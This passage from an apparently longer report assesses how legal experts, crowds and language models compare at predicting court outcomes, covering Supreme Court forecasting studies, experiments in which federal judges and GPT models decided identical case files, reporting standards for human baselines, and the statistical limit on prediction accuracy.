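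Two lawyers' scores give almost no information about how well the average lawyer would do. Xie and colleagues don't publish the two scores separately, so suppose they were 67.0% and 71.6%, which average 69.3%. The standard 95% interval for the average lawyer, calculated from those two scores alone, runs from about 40% to 98%. Two lawyers could easily score this close together by coincidence. Doubling the number of cases would barely change the interval, while adding eight lawyers who varied by a similar amount would shrink it to a few points either side of the average.

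*G4 & the balanced metric family* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends testing new diagnostic technology with many readers and many cases, because readers differ in ability and those differences affect the measured result. Lawyers also differ in ability, so a study that compares a model with two legal experts can safely claim only that the model beat those two, not that it beats lawyers in general.

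### What a study should report

Most of these problems are easier to judge when researchers describe what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists three groups of items on human baselines, all of which can be used just as well for law.

- **People:** how many took part, their qualifications and field, how the researchers recruited them, and anything that might bias the group, such as drawing everyone from one research team.
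- **Performance:** the score, a measure of its uncertainty, the reason for choosing that statistic, and any differences between the human test and the model's.
- **Conditions:** the time allowed, the time people actually took, what they could consult, and how the researchers motivated them.

None of the four legal studies covers everything on this list. The Brazilian study is best on people and uncertainty because it describes its recruitment frankly and gives an interval, but it states no time limit. The Liverpool study reports time, pay and the spread between students. The tribunal study gives the experts' full instructions but no interval, time or method of recruitment. The class action study omits even the number of experts, which is part of STREAM's minimum for reporting.

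Such gaps are common elsewhere. *HumanVQA*'s audit included 49 benchmark reports with a human baseline, of which 47 gave a numerical score but hardly any described the conditions under which it was obtained. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports with STREAM and found many details reported inconsistently and a few missing from all three.

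The largest check, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers 284 papers from language-technology conferences in which people judged long texts written by models. It looked for 20 details that another team would need to repeat each study. Half of the papers gave seven or fewer. 23% didn't state how many people took part, and among those that did, the usual number was three. Among papers with more than one judge, about half reported how well the judges agreed. 9% gave a statistical measure such as a confidence interval, and none used a power analysis to choose the number of samples.

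Those figures are generous, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, however brief. People in those papers rated text, which often has no correct answer, so agreement matters even more than it does in predicting court outcomes. But the number of people, how they were recruited and how uncertain the score is matter equally in both tasks. Careful reporting is also hard. In their main account, Mei and colleagues give their own agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% with a kappa of 0.51, but the sample paragraph they offer for other researchers to copy gives 73% and 0.54.

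The most useful thing to publish is each expert's anonymized answer to each case. Anyone could then calculate agreement, pool the answers, or compare experts and models with a paired test. Semo and colleagues released their experts' labels, so other researchers can run the paired test their paper left out.

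## Experts and models forecasting undecided cases

Undecided cases are a cleaner test of legal prediction than decided ones because nobody can look up the outcome, no model can have memorised it, and no judge has yet written up the facts to fit it. In an appeal, the lower court's account of the facts may favour its own ruling, but a lawyer advising on the appeal would read the same account.

Researchers forecasting undecided cases also can't adjust a method after seeing how it scores. *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (The National Law Review, June 2026) published three legal AI products' forecasts for Chatrie v. United States while the case was pending. The article explains that the ruling and commentary on it would soon appear in legal databases and search results, after which it would be hard to tell whether a "prediction" came from the case documents or from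 the ruling itself.

Most research on forecasting undecided cases concerns the US Supreme Court, where nine justices review a lower court's ruling and usually either affirm it (let it stand) or reverse it. Each term begins in October and the last rulings usually come out by early the next summer, so forecasters can check their predictions within months.

### Eighty-three experts against a set of decision trees

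Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn set out to forecast every case argued before the Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2002. They compared the predictions of legal specialists with those of a simple statistical model. They reported the results in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004) and a shorter article, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004).

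The researchers recruited experts much as a client might, by reading their work, checking their experience and asking knowledgeable colleagues for names. Of the 83 volunteers, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate attorneys. Thirty-eight of the 83 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each expert forecast one or more cases in their own field and did not discuss a case with anyone else assigned to it. The researchers sent them the lower court's opinion and references to the parties' briefs, and let them consult anything else. Before oral argument, each expert predicted "affirm" or "reverse" for the Court as a whole and for each justice.

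The model had much less to go on. It used six facts about each case:

- which federal circuit (regional appeals court) the case came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, the party asking for review, such as an employer or an injured person
- the type of respondent, the party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

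The researchers used the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided to build eleven decision trees, each a series of questions that ends in a forecast. One tree predicted whether the Court would reach a unanimous liberal decision, and another whether it would reach a unanimous conservative one. If exactly one of them predicted unanimity, that prediction was the forecast. Otherwise, the other nine trees each predicted one justice's vote, and the majority of those votes gave the outcome.

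Two affirmative action cases from the University of Michigan show how crude this was. The lower court's ruling was liberal in both, and Justice O'Connor's tree predicted a vote to reverse from that fact alone. This was right for undergraduate admissions (Gratz v. Bollinger) and wrong for the law school (Grutter v. Bollinger). The model couldn't distinguish the cases because they had the same six characteristics.

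It still predicted more outcomes correctly than the experts did.

| | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes, each expert counted separately | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 101 of 171 (59.1%) |
| Case outcomes, majority of the experts on each case | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 40 of 68 (58.8%), with 7 ties counted as wrong |
| Justices' votes | 400 of 600 (66.7%) | 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9%) |

The experts were slightly better than the model at predicting votes but much worse at predicting outcomes. This is possible because the outcome depends only on which side gets five votes. If the Court reverses by 5 to 4, an expert who gets eight votes right but misplaces one member of the majority predicts the wrong outcome, while someone who predicts a 9–0 reversal gets the outcome right with only five correct votes. In the 2002 term, O'Connor often cast the deciding vote, and the experts predicted her votes less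 accurately than any other justice's.

The experts did better than the model in eight cases about judicial power, which mostly raised narrow procedural questions. In Breuer v. Jim's Concrete, about whether a lawsuit could move from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous affirmance, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but reading the statute plausibly helps most when the answer depends on its wording.

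### How much the 2002 result proves

Martin and colleagues found the 16-point gap in outcomes statistically significant (p = 0.025), but their test makes the gap look more secure than it is because it treats the 171 expert predictions as independent. Two or three experts usually predicted the same case, so one surprising ruling could make all of them wrong.

Pooling the experts' predictions avoids that problem but leaves seven cases in which two experts disagreed, with no third to break the tie. If a third expert had been right as often as the experts were overall, the pooled score would have been 64.7%. The model scored 75%, and a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The result is still at least good evidence that these experts had no large advantage over a crude model, so *What's Law Got to Do With It?* (2004), a legal expert's reply to the study, goes too far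 in questioning whether the numbers tell "any story at all".

A coding error also weakened the value of publishing the forecasts in advance. The researchers posted them online before oral argument, but the model's posted forecasts did not match its trees. The researchers later replaced these forecasts, and the 75% appears to come from the corrected version.

The base rate is a bigger reason for doubt. The Supreme Court chooses its cases and tends to take those it thinks the lower court got wrong, so it reverses more often than it affirms. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) quotes figures showing that the Court reversed in 63% of cases over 35 terms. If 2002 was a typical term, the experts would have scored higher by predicting reversal every time.

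Part of the model's success may also have come from predicting the more common outcome. Stiglitz rebuilt a slightly simplified version for the term that began in October 2024. It got 72% of outcomes right, while always answering "reverse" would have got 73%. The Court had changed a great deal by then, so this result doesn't show that the model lacked skill in 2002, but it does make the model's 75% accuracy that year seem less impressive.

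The study would be more useful as an expert baseline if it showed whether attorneys who argue appeals predict better than academics, but Martin and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two groups. If the 12 attorneys made their proportional share of the predictions, they made about 25, and the margin of error on their score would be around 19 points either way. Even a large lead over the academics would therefore be weak evidence that appellate attorneys in general predict better.

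### The FantasySCOTUS crowd

In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which anyone can predict the justices' votes. Players earn points for correct votes, and the top prize has ranged from a trophy to $10,000. Katz and colleagues analysed predictions from the 2011 to 2016 terms, made by 7,284 participants on 425 cases. Most players took part in only one term, and six took part in every term.

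Players could change their predictions until midnight before a ruling, and the study used each player's last one. They could therefore hear the oral argument and read months of commentary before their final prediction, which the 2002 experts could not. The players were not necessarily lawyers, so their score is a crowd baseline rather than an expert one.

Katz and colleagues tried 277,201 ways of combining the predictions. The methods varied in how many players they included, how many earlier cases a player had to have predicted, and how much weight they gave the better players. The table shows four of them.

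| Method | Accuracy on case outcomes |
|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 64.6% |
| Majority of all players | 66.4% |
| Best player so far | 65.7% |
| Best player so far with at least five earlier cases | 72.8% |
| Top 22 players with at least five earlier cases, weighted by rank | 80.8% |

In the last method, the top-ranked player's prediction counted about eight times as much as the 22nd's. The method ranked players for each case using only earlier cases. But Katz and colleagues identified it as the best of the 277,201 methods after they knew all the outcomes, which someone choosing a method in 2011 could not have done. The average method gives a fairer estimate of what such a crowd can do. It beat "reverse" by 9.5 points, which puts its accuracy at about 74%.

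The simple majority did surprisingly badly for a crowd of thousands. It got only about eight more cases right than always answering "reverse" would have, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by its published accuracy and F-score, it predicted a reversal in only about 44% of cases, while the Court reversed in almost 65%. The best method predicted reversals at about the right rate, so the better players may have had an advantage partly because they knew how often the Court reverses.

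Blackman's *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* reports one small comparison between the crowd and an expert on the same pending cases. The league got 11 right (79%), and the expert, from SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, got 9 (64%). These percentages imply that there were 14 cases, so a lead of two is very weak evidence of which was the better forecaster.

### Language models and the 2024 term

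Stiglitz made the most detailed recent comparison of a language model with human forecasters. He fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. The model's input came from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. The crowd in the table is FantasySCOTUS.

| Forecaster | Case outcomes | Justices' votes | Time of forecast |
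|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 82% | 74% | End of oral argument |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 81% | Up to the ruling |
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% | Any time |

These cases had already been decided by the time of the test, so this is a simulation of forecasting, though a careful one. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the term began, so the model can't have memorised the rulings. However, Stiglitz used other language models to turn the briefs and transcripts into a structured summary of each case. If those models' training data included the rulings, the summaries could have leaked information about the outcomes.

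The model's six-point lead over the crowd also amounts to only three or four cases, since the test covered about 56. The 95% interval for the model's 82% runs from about 70% to 90%, which includes both the crowd's score and the base rate. Stiglitz himself urges caution about the sample size. There is better evidence that the model learned to do more than always answer "reverse", since its macro-F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.42 for that strategy. But it still missed many affirmances.

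The crowd had more information than the model because players could read commentary and wait until just before the ruling to make their final predictions. The model did well on outcomes despite this disadvantage. The crowd's seven-point lead on votes may partly reflect the extra information, but nobody has tested how much of the lead would remain if players had to finalize their predictions when the argument ended.

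Stiglitz trained one version of the model with oral argument transcripts and one without, and found that the transcripts substantially improved its predictions, especially for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor. The 2002 experts answered before argument, which is another reason not to compare their 59% with the scores of later crowds and models.

General-purpose models can also do well without fine-tuning. Stiglitz cites a 2026 manuscript in which Amit Haim and colleagues prompted several models to predict cases from the 2023 term. The models got between 76% and 82% of outcomes right, slightly below the human crowd for that term. The Court finished that term in mid-2024, so any model trained later could have learned the outcomes.

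### Models tested on the 2025 term

Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, reduced the risk of memorisation by testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in a newer term, which began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term began, so their original training could not have included the rulings.

Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual accuracy figures overstated the models' performance. Much of the models' success in predicting individual votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment. A forecaster who always puts the six conservatives on one side and the three liberals on the other will get many votes right without knowing anything about the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court later decided on narrow technical grounds.

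Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* reports a similar result from an informal test on the previous term. A popular AI model, given the briefs from each case, predicted a unanimous ruling in 21% of cases, while 42% were unanimous. Underpredicting unanimity lowers accuracy on individual votes but not necessarily on outcomes, since a model that predicts a 6–3 reversal is still right about the winner if the Court reverses 9–0.

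Other tests of pending cases are closer to demonstrations. In the Chatrie test, CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé all received the same petition, briefs, case record and argument transcript. All three predicted a reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2, and the predictions differed only on Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett. The forecast was bold in that it went against 14 of the 15 appeals judges below, who had voted to affirm, but the base rate also favors reversal. The National Law Review acknowledges that one case, with one run per product, can't establish that a tool is reliable.

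The Economist's SCOTUSbot models each justice from their votes, speeches and writings. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* calls two earlier versions "reasonably accurate", which is too vague to compare with an expert score. For the 2025 term, Good Judgment Open's *SCOTUSbot Forecasting Challenge* invited people to compete with the models on some of the most consequential cases. People and models forecast the same undecided cases in such a contest, but anyone can enter, and entrants may have no legal training.

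There is still no good comparison of legal experts with current language models on the same undecided cases. The Forecasting Project compared experts with a model from 2002, and the later studies compare models with a self-selected crowd. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), Blackman, who helped to build an earlier prediction algorithm, writes that an AI agent's prediction will now be "far more accurate" than that algorithm's, but he gives no scores.

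Forecasting results outside law make it plausible that current models would do well against lawyers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on standard forecasting questions. The best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems, and general models are about six months behind. Supreme Court cases may differ from those questions. However, the models in the studies above are at least a year old, so their scores probably understate what the best systems can do now.

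### About sixty cases a year

The main obstacle to a better test is the small number of cases. At 60 cases a term, it would take more than six years to collect the 380 or so needed for a good chance of detecting a 10-point lead, and by then the model would be out of date. Researchers could test a newer model each term, but each comparison would then rest on only 60 cases.

Some cases never produce an outcome that can be used to score forecasts. Martin and colleagues excluded 8 of the 76 argued cases, including three that the Court dismissed without an opinion and two in which it split evenly. Thousands of FantasySCOTUS predictions could not be scored because the parties settled or the Court dropped the case.

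The Supreme Court is also an unusual court. It mostly hears difficult appeals on which lower courts may disagree, and it can change the law as it decides them, so a lawyer who knows the existing law well may still get the outcome wrong. But the same nine people decide almost every case, and they leave a much longer public record of votes, opinions and questions than an employment tribunal judge does. Accurately predicting Supreme Court decisions therefore doesn't mean that a lawyer or a model could forecast the outcome of a routine claim for unpaid wages.

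Forecasting at lower courts would provide far more cases, but many parties settle before any ruling, and the rest may wait years for one. A study that stopped after 12 months would mostly score simple or undefended claims, because those are decided first, and its baseline could overstate expert accuracy.

Public commentary creates another difficulty, because journalists and law professors publish forecasts before major rulings, and an expert or a model with a search tool could repeat them. If both did, they would score about the same, and the study would have measured the quality of the commentary. Stiglitz kept commentary out of his model's input partly for this reason. The National Law Review prompted the three products to use only the uploaded documents but could not check whether they did.

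Researchers could give experts and models the same file of briefs and transcripts and collect their forecasts on the day the argument ends. They could then let both groups read the commentary and forecast again. Stiglitz already publishes live forecasts from his model on a research log. A panel of Supreme Court advocates forecasting the same cases by the same deadline would provide the expert baseline that these recent tests lack.

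## What a court outcome measures

An expert whose prediction is scored as wrong in one of these studies may still have judged the law, and even the court, correctly. In many cases, no court made a decision. In others, a different judge might have ruled the opposite way on the same documents, or the judge may have disregarded the law that the expert applied correctly.

### Cases that the parties ended themselves

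The problem is clearest in the US class actions. Of the roughly 10,800 lawsuits that Semo and colleagues labelled, 48.6% settled, which counts as a win for the plaintiff, and 42.2% ended in an uncontested dismissal, which counts as a loss. The parties therefore ended about 91% of the cases themselves. Courts dismissed another 7% at the defendant's request, and the remaining 2% ended in other ways. A US judge normally has to approve a settlement that binds a whole class, but approving it doesn't involve deciding who was right.

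Semo and colleagues describe the task as estimating how the court will decide. But if the 200 cases their experts read were typical, the parties ended about 182 of them and courts dismissed only about 14 on a motion. The experts mostly had to predict whether a company would pay, which depends on legal costs and publicity as well as on the law. Suppose a lawyer predicts that a weak complaint about a food label will lose, and the manufacturer then pays a modest sum to avoid two years of litigation. The lawyer gets no credit, although a judge might well have dismissed the claim. An uncontested dismissal can mislead in the other direction, since the plaintiff may have dropped the lawsuit because the company paid them privately.

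Settlements still carry some information about the law, because both sides consider what a judge would do when they bargain. But the labels may have favoured the model. Longformer was trained on 6,877 complaints, enough to learn which kinds of lawsuit companies tend to settle, and Semo and colleagues found that some areas of law correlated strongly with one outcome. Lawyers are trained more to judge which claims are sound. The experts' 53% is therefore weak evidence about how well lawyers predict courts.

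Employment tribunal outcomes are closer to legal decisions, though about a fifth of the cases end without a ruling on the merits. A tribunal that rejects a late claim is applying the law, and a lawyer who knows the dates can foresee the result. But the label "claimant loses" covers both a worker whose employer acted fairly and a worker who was unfairly dismissed but missed the deadline. An expert could correctly judge the second worker's dismissal unfair and still choose the wrong label.

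Researchers could report the experts' score separately for each type of ending, which would keep all the cases and show where the experts made errors. Leaving out every case that the parties ended themselves would make the sample unrepresentative. The remaining cases would probably include a higher share of close calls, since people have less reason to keep litigating when the result is obvious.

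*AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) covers 471 US negligence cases, nearly all of them appeals. Most negligence claims settle before trial, but judges ruled on all of these. An appeal court decides whether a legal error affected the trial and doesn't hear the evidence again, so it can uphold a verdict that its judges would not have reached themselves.

Sesodia and colleagues also expect experts to score close to 100% on a good dataset. That would require judges to decide like cases alike, which they do not always do.

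### Sixty-one judges and one car accident

Court records are a poor way to measure how much judges differ. Immigration judges, for example, vary widely in their decisions on releasing detainees, but each judge sees different detainees, so some of the variation may come from the cases. An experiment can remove that doubt by giving several judges the same case papers. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) did this with 61 US federal judges.

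The judges read about Beatrice Parker, who was badly injured in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. An earlier judge had put her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied. They had 50 minutes, memoranda from both sides and the full text of every authority cited.

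In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, some judges sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard. Judges there look for whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and use its law. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where Parker and Rodgers both lived. They also switched which of the two states was the home and which was the place of the accident, and they made either Parker or Rodgers more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

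This gave eight versions of the case. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports for each version. "Correct" means consistent with the experimenters' view of the law.

| Court | Accident in | More sympathetic party | Correct law | Judges who applied it | Judges who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Kansas | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 7 | 6 |
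| South Dakota | Kansas | Defendant | Nebraska | 9 | 3 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Kansas | 2 | 9 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Defendant | Kansas | 4 | 8 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Plaintiff | Kansas | 1 | 2 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Defendant | Kansas | 2 | 0 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 4 | 0 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Defendant | Nebraska | 3 | 1 |

Of the 61 judges, 32 (52%) applied the correct law. Among pairs of judges who read the same South Dakota papers, about 45% disagreed, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. Sympathy had no significant effect.

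The experiment may exaggerate how much judges differ in ordinary work. The case was invented, nothing was at stake, and choice of law under a vague standard leaves more room for disagreement than a claim for an unpaid invoice. Still, it shows that a lawyer who doesn't know which judge will hear a case can only predict the answer most judges would give, and will be wrong whenever the case goes to a judge who disagrees. Someone who knew the majority's answer to every version of the case would still have missed 17 of the 61 rulings.

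The tribunal experts and the class action experts made their predictions without the judge's name. Practising lawyers often know who the judge will be before the hearing. Part of the Gemma-4 model's lead over the tribunal experts may come from information about who the judge was.

### Right about the law and wrong about the judge

Posner and Saran gave the same papers to OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran each of the eight versions 25 times, and the model applied the correct law in all 200 runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Some older models without built-in reasoning did slightly worse than the judges.

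GPT-5 had a different task from the experts in the earlier studies. Its prompt told it that it was a federal judge and asked which state's law applied, not how another judge would rule. Its perfect answers would have correctly predicted only 52% of the 61 real rulings. Always answering "Nebraska" would have correctly predicted 69%, because the judges chose the law without a cap that often.

So the best performer on the law would have been a poor forecaster, and the same can happen to a human expert. A lawyer who reads the South Dakota papers and correctly concludes that Kansas law applies will usually lose the mark if the answer key records what a judge did. A study therefore has to tell its experts and models whether to predict the ruling or decide the case themselves, and a score on one task cannot replace a score on the other.

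The 200 runs show that one model gives stable answers to eight versions of a single problem. They are not comparable to 200 judges, because the variation in the human results reflects differences between 61 people with separate careers and habits.

### A war crimes appeal

An earlier experiment found a gap between judges and models. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal issue was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

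Half the judges received a precedent that required such proof, which favoured reversing the conviction. The others received one that did not, which favoured upholding it. The experimenters also invented two defendants, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026; first version January 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. It compared 100 runs of the model with the answers of 31 judges and of 91 law students from a follow-up study. The table gives the share of each group that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

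| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% (4 of 10) | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% (7 of 7) | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% (5 of 6) | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% (7 of 8) | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld the conviction 93% of the time when the defendant was unsympathetic and 56% of the time when the defendant was sympathetic. The precedent had no significant effect on their decisions, and they upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured upholding. Students and GPT-4o responded to the precedent and largely ignored the defendant's character. Posner and Saran call this formalism, which means following legal rules whatever the consequences, and they call the judges' approach legal realism.

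These labels somewhat overstate the results. Almost all of the judges' response to sympathy comes from six of them, who reversed the sympathetic defendant's conviction despite a precedent for upholding it. GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in 38 of the 50 runs where the precedent favoured reversal. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so this was not necessarily a legal mistake, but GPT-4o followed precedent less faithfully than the students did.

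The judges and GPT-4o also had slightly different materials. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o's input limit, so the model worked from summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The judges could open the full documents but could not have read them in 55 minutes. The newer experiment with GPT-5 avoided this difference because the whole file fitted into one prompt.

Spamann and Kloehn also asked law professors to predict the result. The professors expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character, but the defendant's character mattered more. This suggests that academic lawyers, who are common in expert baselines, make some of their errors because they expect judges to follow the law more closely than judges do.

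GPT-4o had the same difficulty. Among other prompts, Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy, but it kept dismissing sympathy as legally irrelevant. One likely reason is that a model trained on judicial opinions learns the reasons judges give. None of the judges who favoured the sympathetic defendant mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so someone who studied only those reasons would not learn that sympathy mattered.

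### Mistakes or discretion

A reader comparing the scores of 100% and 52% might conclude that judges get the law wrong about half the time. There is a strong argument that at least some of the rulings were mistakes. Parker would receive $750,000 or $250,000 depending on which judge read her file, which is hard to defend to the party who loses out. Posner said in a lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the judges in the car accident case occasionally made factual or legal errors, while the models made none.

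Judges departed from the "correct" law 29 times, and 26 of those departures came under South Dakota's standard. That standard lets a judge weigh several connections to a state, and Posner and Saran are unsure that South Dakota law requires the law of the parties' shared home state. Of the 13 judges who were given Wyoming's clear rule, 10 followed it. The other three rulings are the only firm evidence of legal error, and 13 judges are too few to support an error rate for judges in general.

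The 2021 draft of Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* reported fairly strong evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but the published abstract calls the evidence weak at best.

Posner and Saran suggest that many judges were trying to do justice. The file described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and a cap would have denied her two-thirds of what a court had already found she was owed. Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, compared with the 46% that the experimenters thought the law required. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, so a judge can have respectable legal reasons for disliking them. Disliking caps is also different from sympathizing with the plaintiff, since a judge can believe that an unpleasant plaintiff deserves full compensation.

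Dislike of the cap could explain why 17 of 23 judges chose Nebraska law in the South Dakota cases even though both parties came from Kansas. It can't explain why 9 of 25 judges imposed the cap when both parties came from Nebraska. Those judges may have given more weight to where the accident happened, which a standard arguably allows, or they may have misread the authorities.

The war crimes results are harder to defend as discretion. Posner and Saran point out that remorse could be legally relevant as evidence of what the defendant had intended. But the judges could have cited remorse if they thought it was a good legal reason, and none did. Posner defended the judges differently in his lecture. Models decide like law students, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but experienced judges can be better than students overall and still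 be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the language model Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, goes further and treats departures from strict formalism as essential to judging. The experiments can't establish that, because they measure how often judges depart from a rule, not whether a departure was wise, which depends on a view of what judges are for. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) has the same difficulty, because it makes the case for AI judges depend on whether they are more accurate than human ones. Nathalie Smuha argues, in an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), that any attempt to improve judging with AI presupposes an ideal of good judging.

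### When the court changes the law

In common-law countries such as the UK and the US, judges make law as well as apply it, because later courts follow their rulings. Some cases have no settled answer until the judge decides them. Eric Alston and William Lehr's abstract, in *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026), describes three kinds: new situations that the law did not anticipate, standards too imprecise to settle whether the facts meet them, and conflicts between values with no common measure.

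The war crimes tribunal is an example, though it is not a common-law court. In 2004 its appeal judges treated specific direction as necessary for aiding and abetting. In 2013 they acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the general on whom the experiment was based, because the prosecution had not proved it. In 2014 they held in another case that it was not required. A lawyer who predicted in 2013 that Perišić's conviction would stand, because the requirement was bad law, would have been marked wrong, even though the court adopted the same view a year later. The outcome of Perišić's case is therefore a doubtful measure of that lawyer's judgement, although it correctly records what the court did.

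Formal law also gives less guidance in open cases than it did in Parker's. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that asked five AI systems whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the baseline test, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The systems were giving advice rather than rulings, but their answers show how far models can diverge when the law leaves a choice. Posner and Saran worry that formalist AI judges could harm the rule of law if human departures from the rules help the law develop and keep public support.

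None of this helps a client who has to decide next week whether to settle. Semo and colleagues note that lawyers already advise clients on their chances, and that advice has to account for what the court is likely to do, whether or not the decision is wise. Suppose Rodgers's lawyer were preparing for the South Dakota case in which both parties came from Kansas. On the experimenters' reading of the law, Parker should get $250,000. But 17 of the 23 judges who decided that case chose the law that gave her $750,000, so the average award was about $620,000. Advising Rodgers to refuse any settlement above $250,000 would probably cost him a great deal of money, even though his lawyer would have the better legal argument.

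For that client, the court's actual decision is the right standard for scoring predictions. It would be a worse standard for a model meant to help judges decide such cases, because a model that matched these rulings perfectly would have learned to avoid the cap even where the law imposes it.

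## Whether an expert score is an upper limit for a model

The best argument for treating an expert score as an upper limit is that experts know the law, so their errors should come mainly from facts the case summary leaves out. If two employment specialists read a summary and can't tell who won, the summary may not contain the answer, and a model that reads the same summary lacks the same facts.

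This argument would justify the phrase "upper bound", which Xie and colleagues used in their instructions to the tribunal experts. Missing facts do limit every predictor, but the argument is weak where it assumes that experts extract everything useful from the facts they have.

Facts missing from a case summary can also affect how it is written. If an employer never responded to a claim, the summary may give only the worker's side. A lawyer might not notice this, but a model trained on thousands of summaries could learn that the worker usually wins when the account is one-sided.

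### The best achievable accuracy

Suppose that many cases have the same summary, and that claimants win a share p of them. Someone who sees only the summary can't tell these cases apart. Answering "wins" every time is right in a share p of the cases, and answering "loses" every time is right in 1 − p. Mixing the two answers at random gives an accuracy somewhere in between. The best achievable accuracy on these cases is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p, and the upper limit for a whole test set is the average of that number over all its cases:

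upper limit = average of max(p, 1 − p)

With more than two labels, the limit is the average probability of the most likely label.

If p is 0.8, the limit is 80%. An expert who guesses in proportion to the odds, answering "wins" in 80% of these cases and "loses" in the other 20%, is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. By the same calculation, two such experts working independently agree 68% of the time. Although they know the odds exactly, their accuracy and their agreement are both 12 percentage points below the limit.

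Lawyers' judgement of close cases varies. One might give more weight to the employer's thorough investigation and another to the worker's long service, and the same lawyer might weigh the two differently a week later. This variation lowers their scores much as random answers would.

The next table applies the calculation to an invented set of 100 cases.

| Kind of case | Number of cases | Chance of the likelier outcome | Best predictor gets right | Expert guessing by the odds gets right |
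|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | 95% | 38 | 36.2 |
| Leaning one way | 40 | 70% | 28 | 23.2 |
| Even | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| All | 100 | | 76 | 69.4 |

Even the best predictor gets 24 cases wrong, though none of those errors come from poor judgement. The expert falls short of it mostly on cases where one outcome is more likely than the other and always predicting that outcome gives a better score.

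The limit on accuracy depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose 100 dismissals all look unfair from the summary, but claimants win only 70 of them because the other 30 filed too late. Knowing the filing dates would raise the limit from 70% to 100%. A model that also knows the judge's name, or remembers the outcome from its training data, therefore has a higher limit than an expert who has only the summary. The limit is also a long-run average, so a predictor with a limit of 80% could score 85% on a test of 200 cases by luck.

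In the long run, experts who use only the summary can't beat the limit, so the limit is at least as high as their score, which is about 69% for the tribunal summaries. When two experts disagree on a case, at least one of them has missed the most likely outcome, unless two outcomes were equally likely. The tribunal experts disagreed on an estimated 35% of cases, so their average score is almost certainly below the limit, though we can't tell from this how far below.

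### Agreement as a supposed limit

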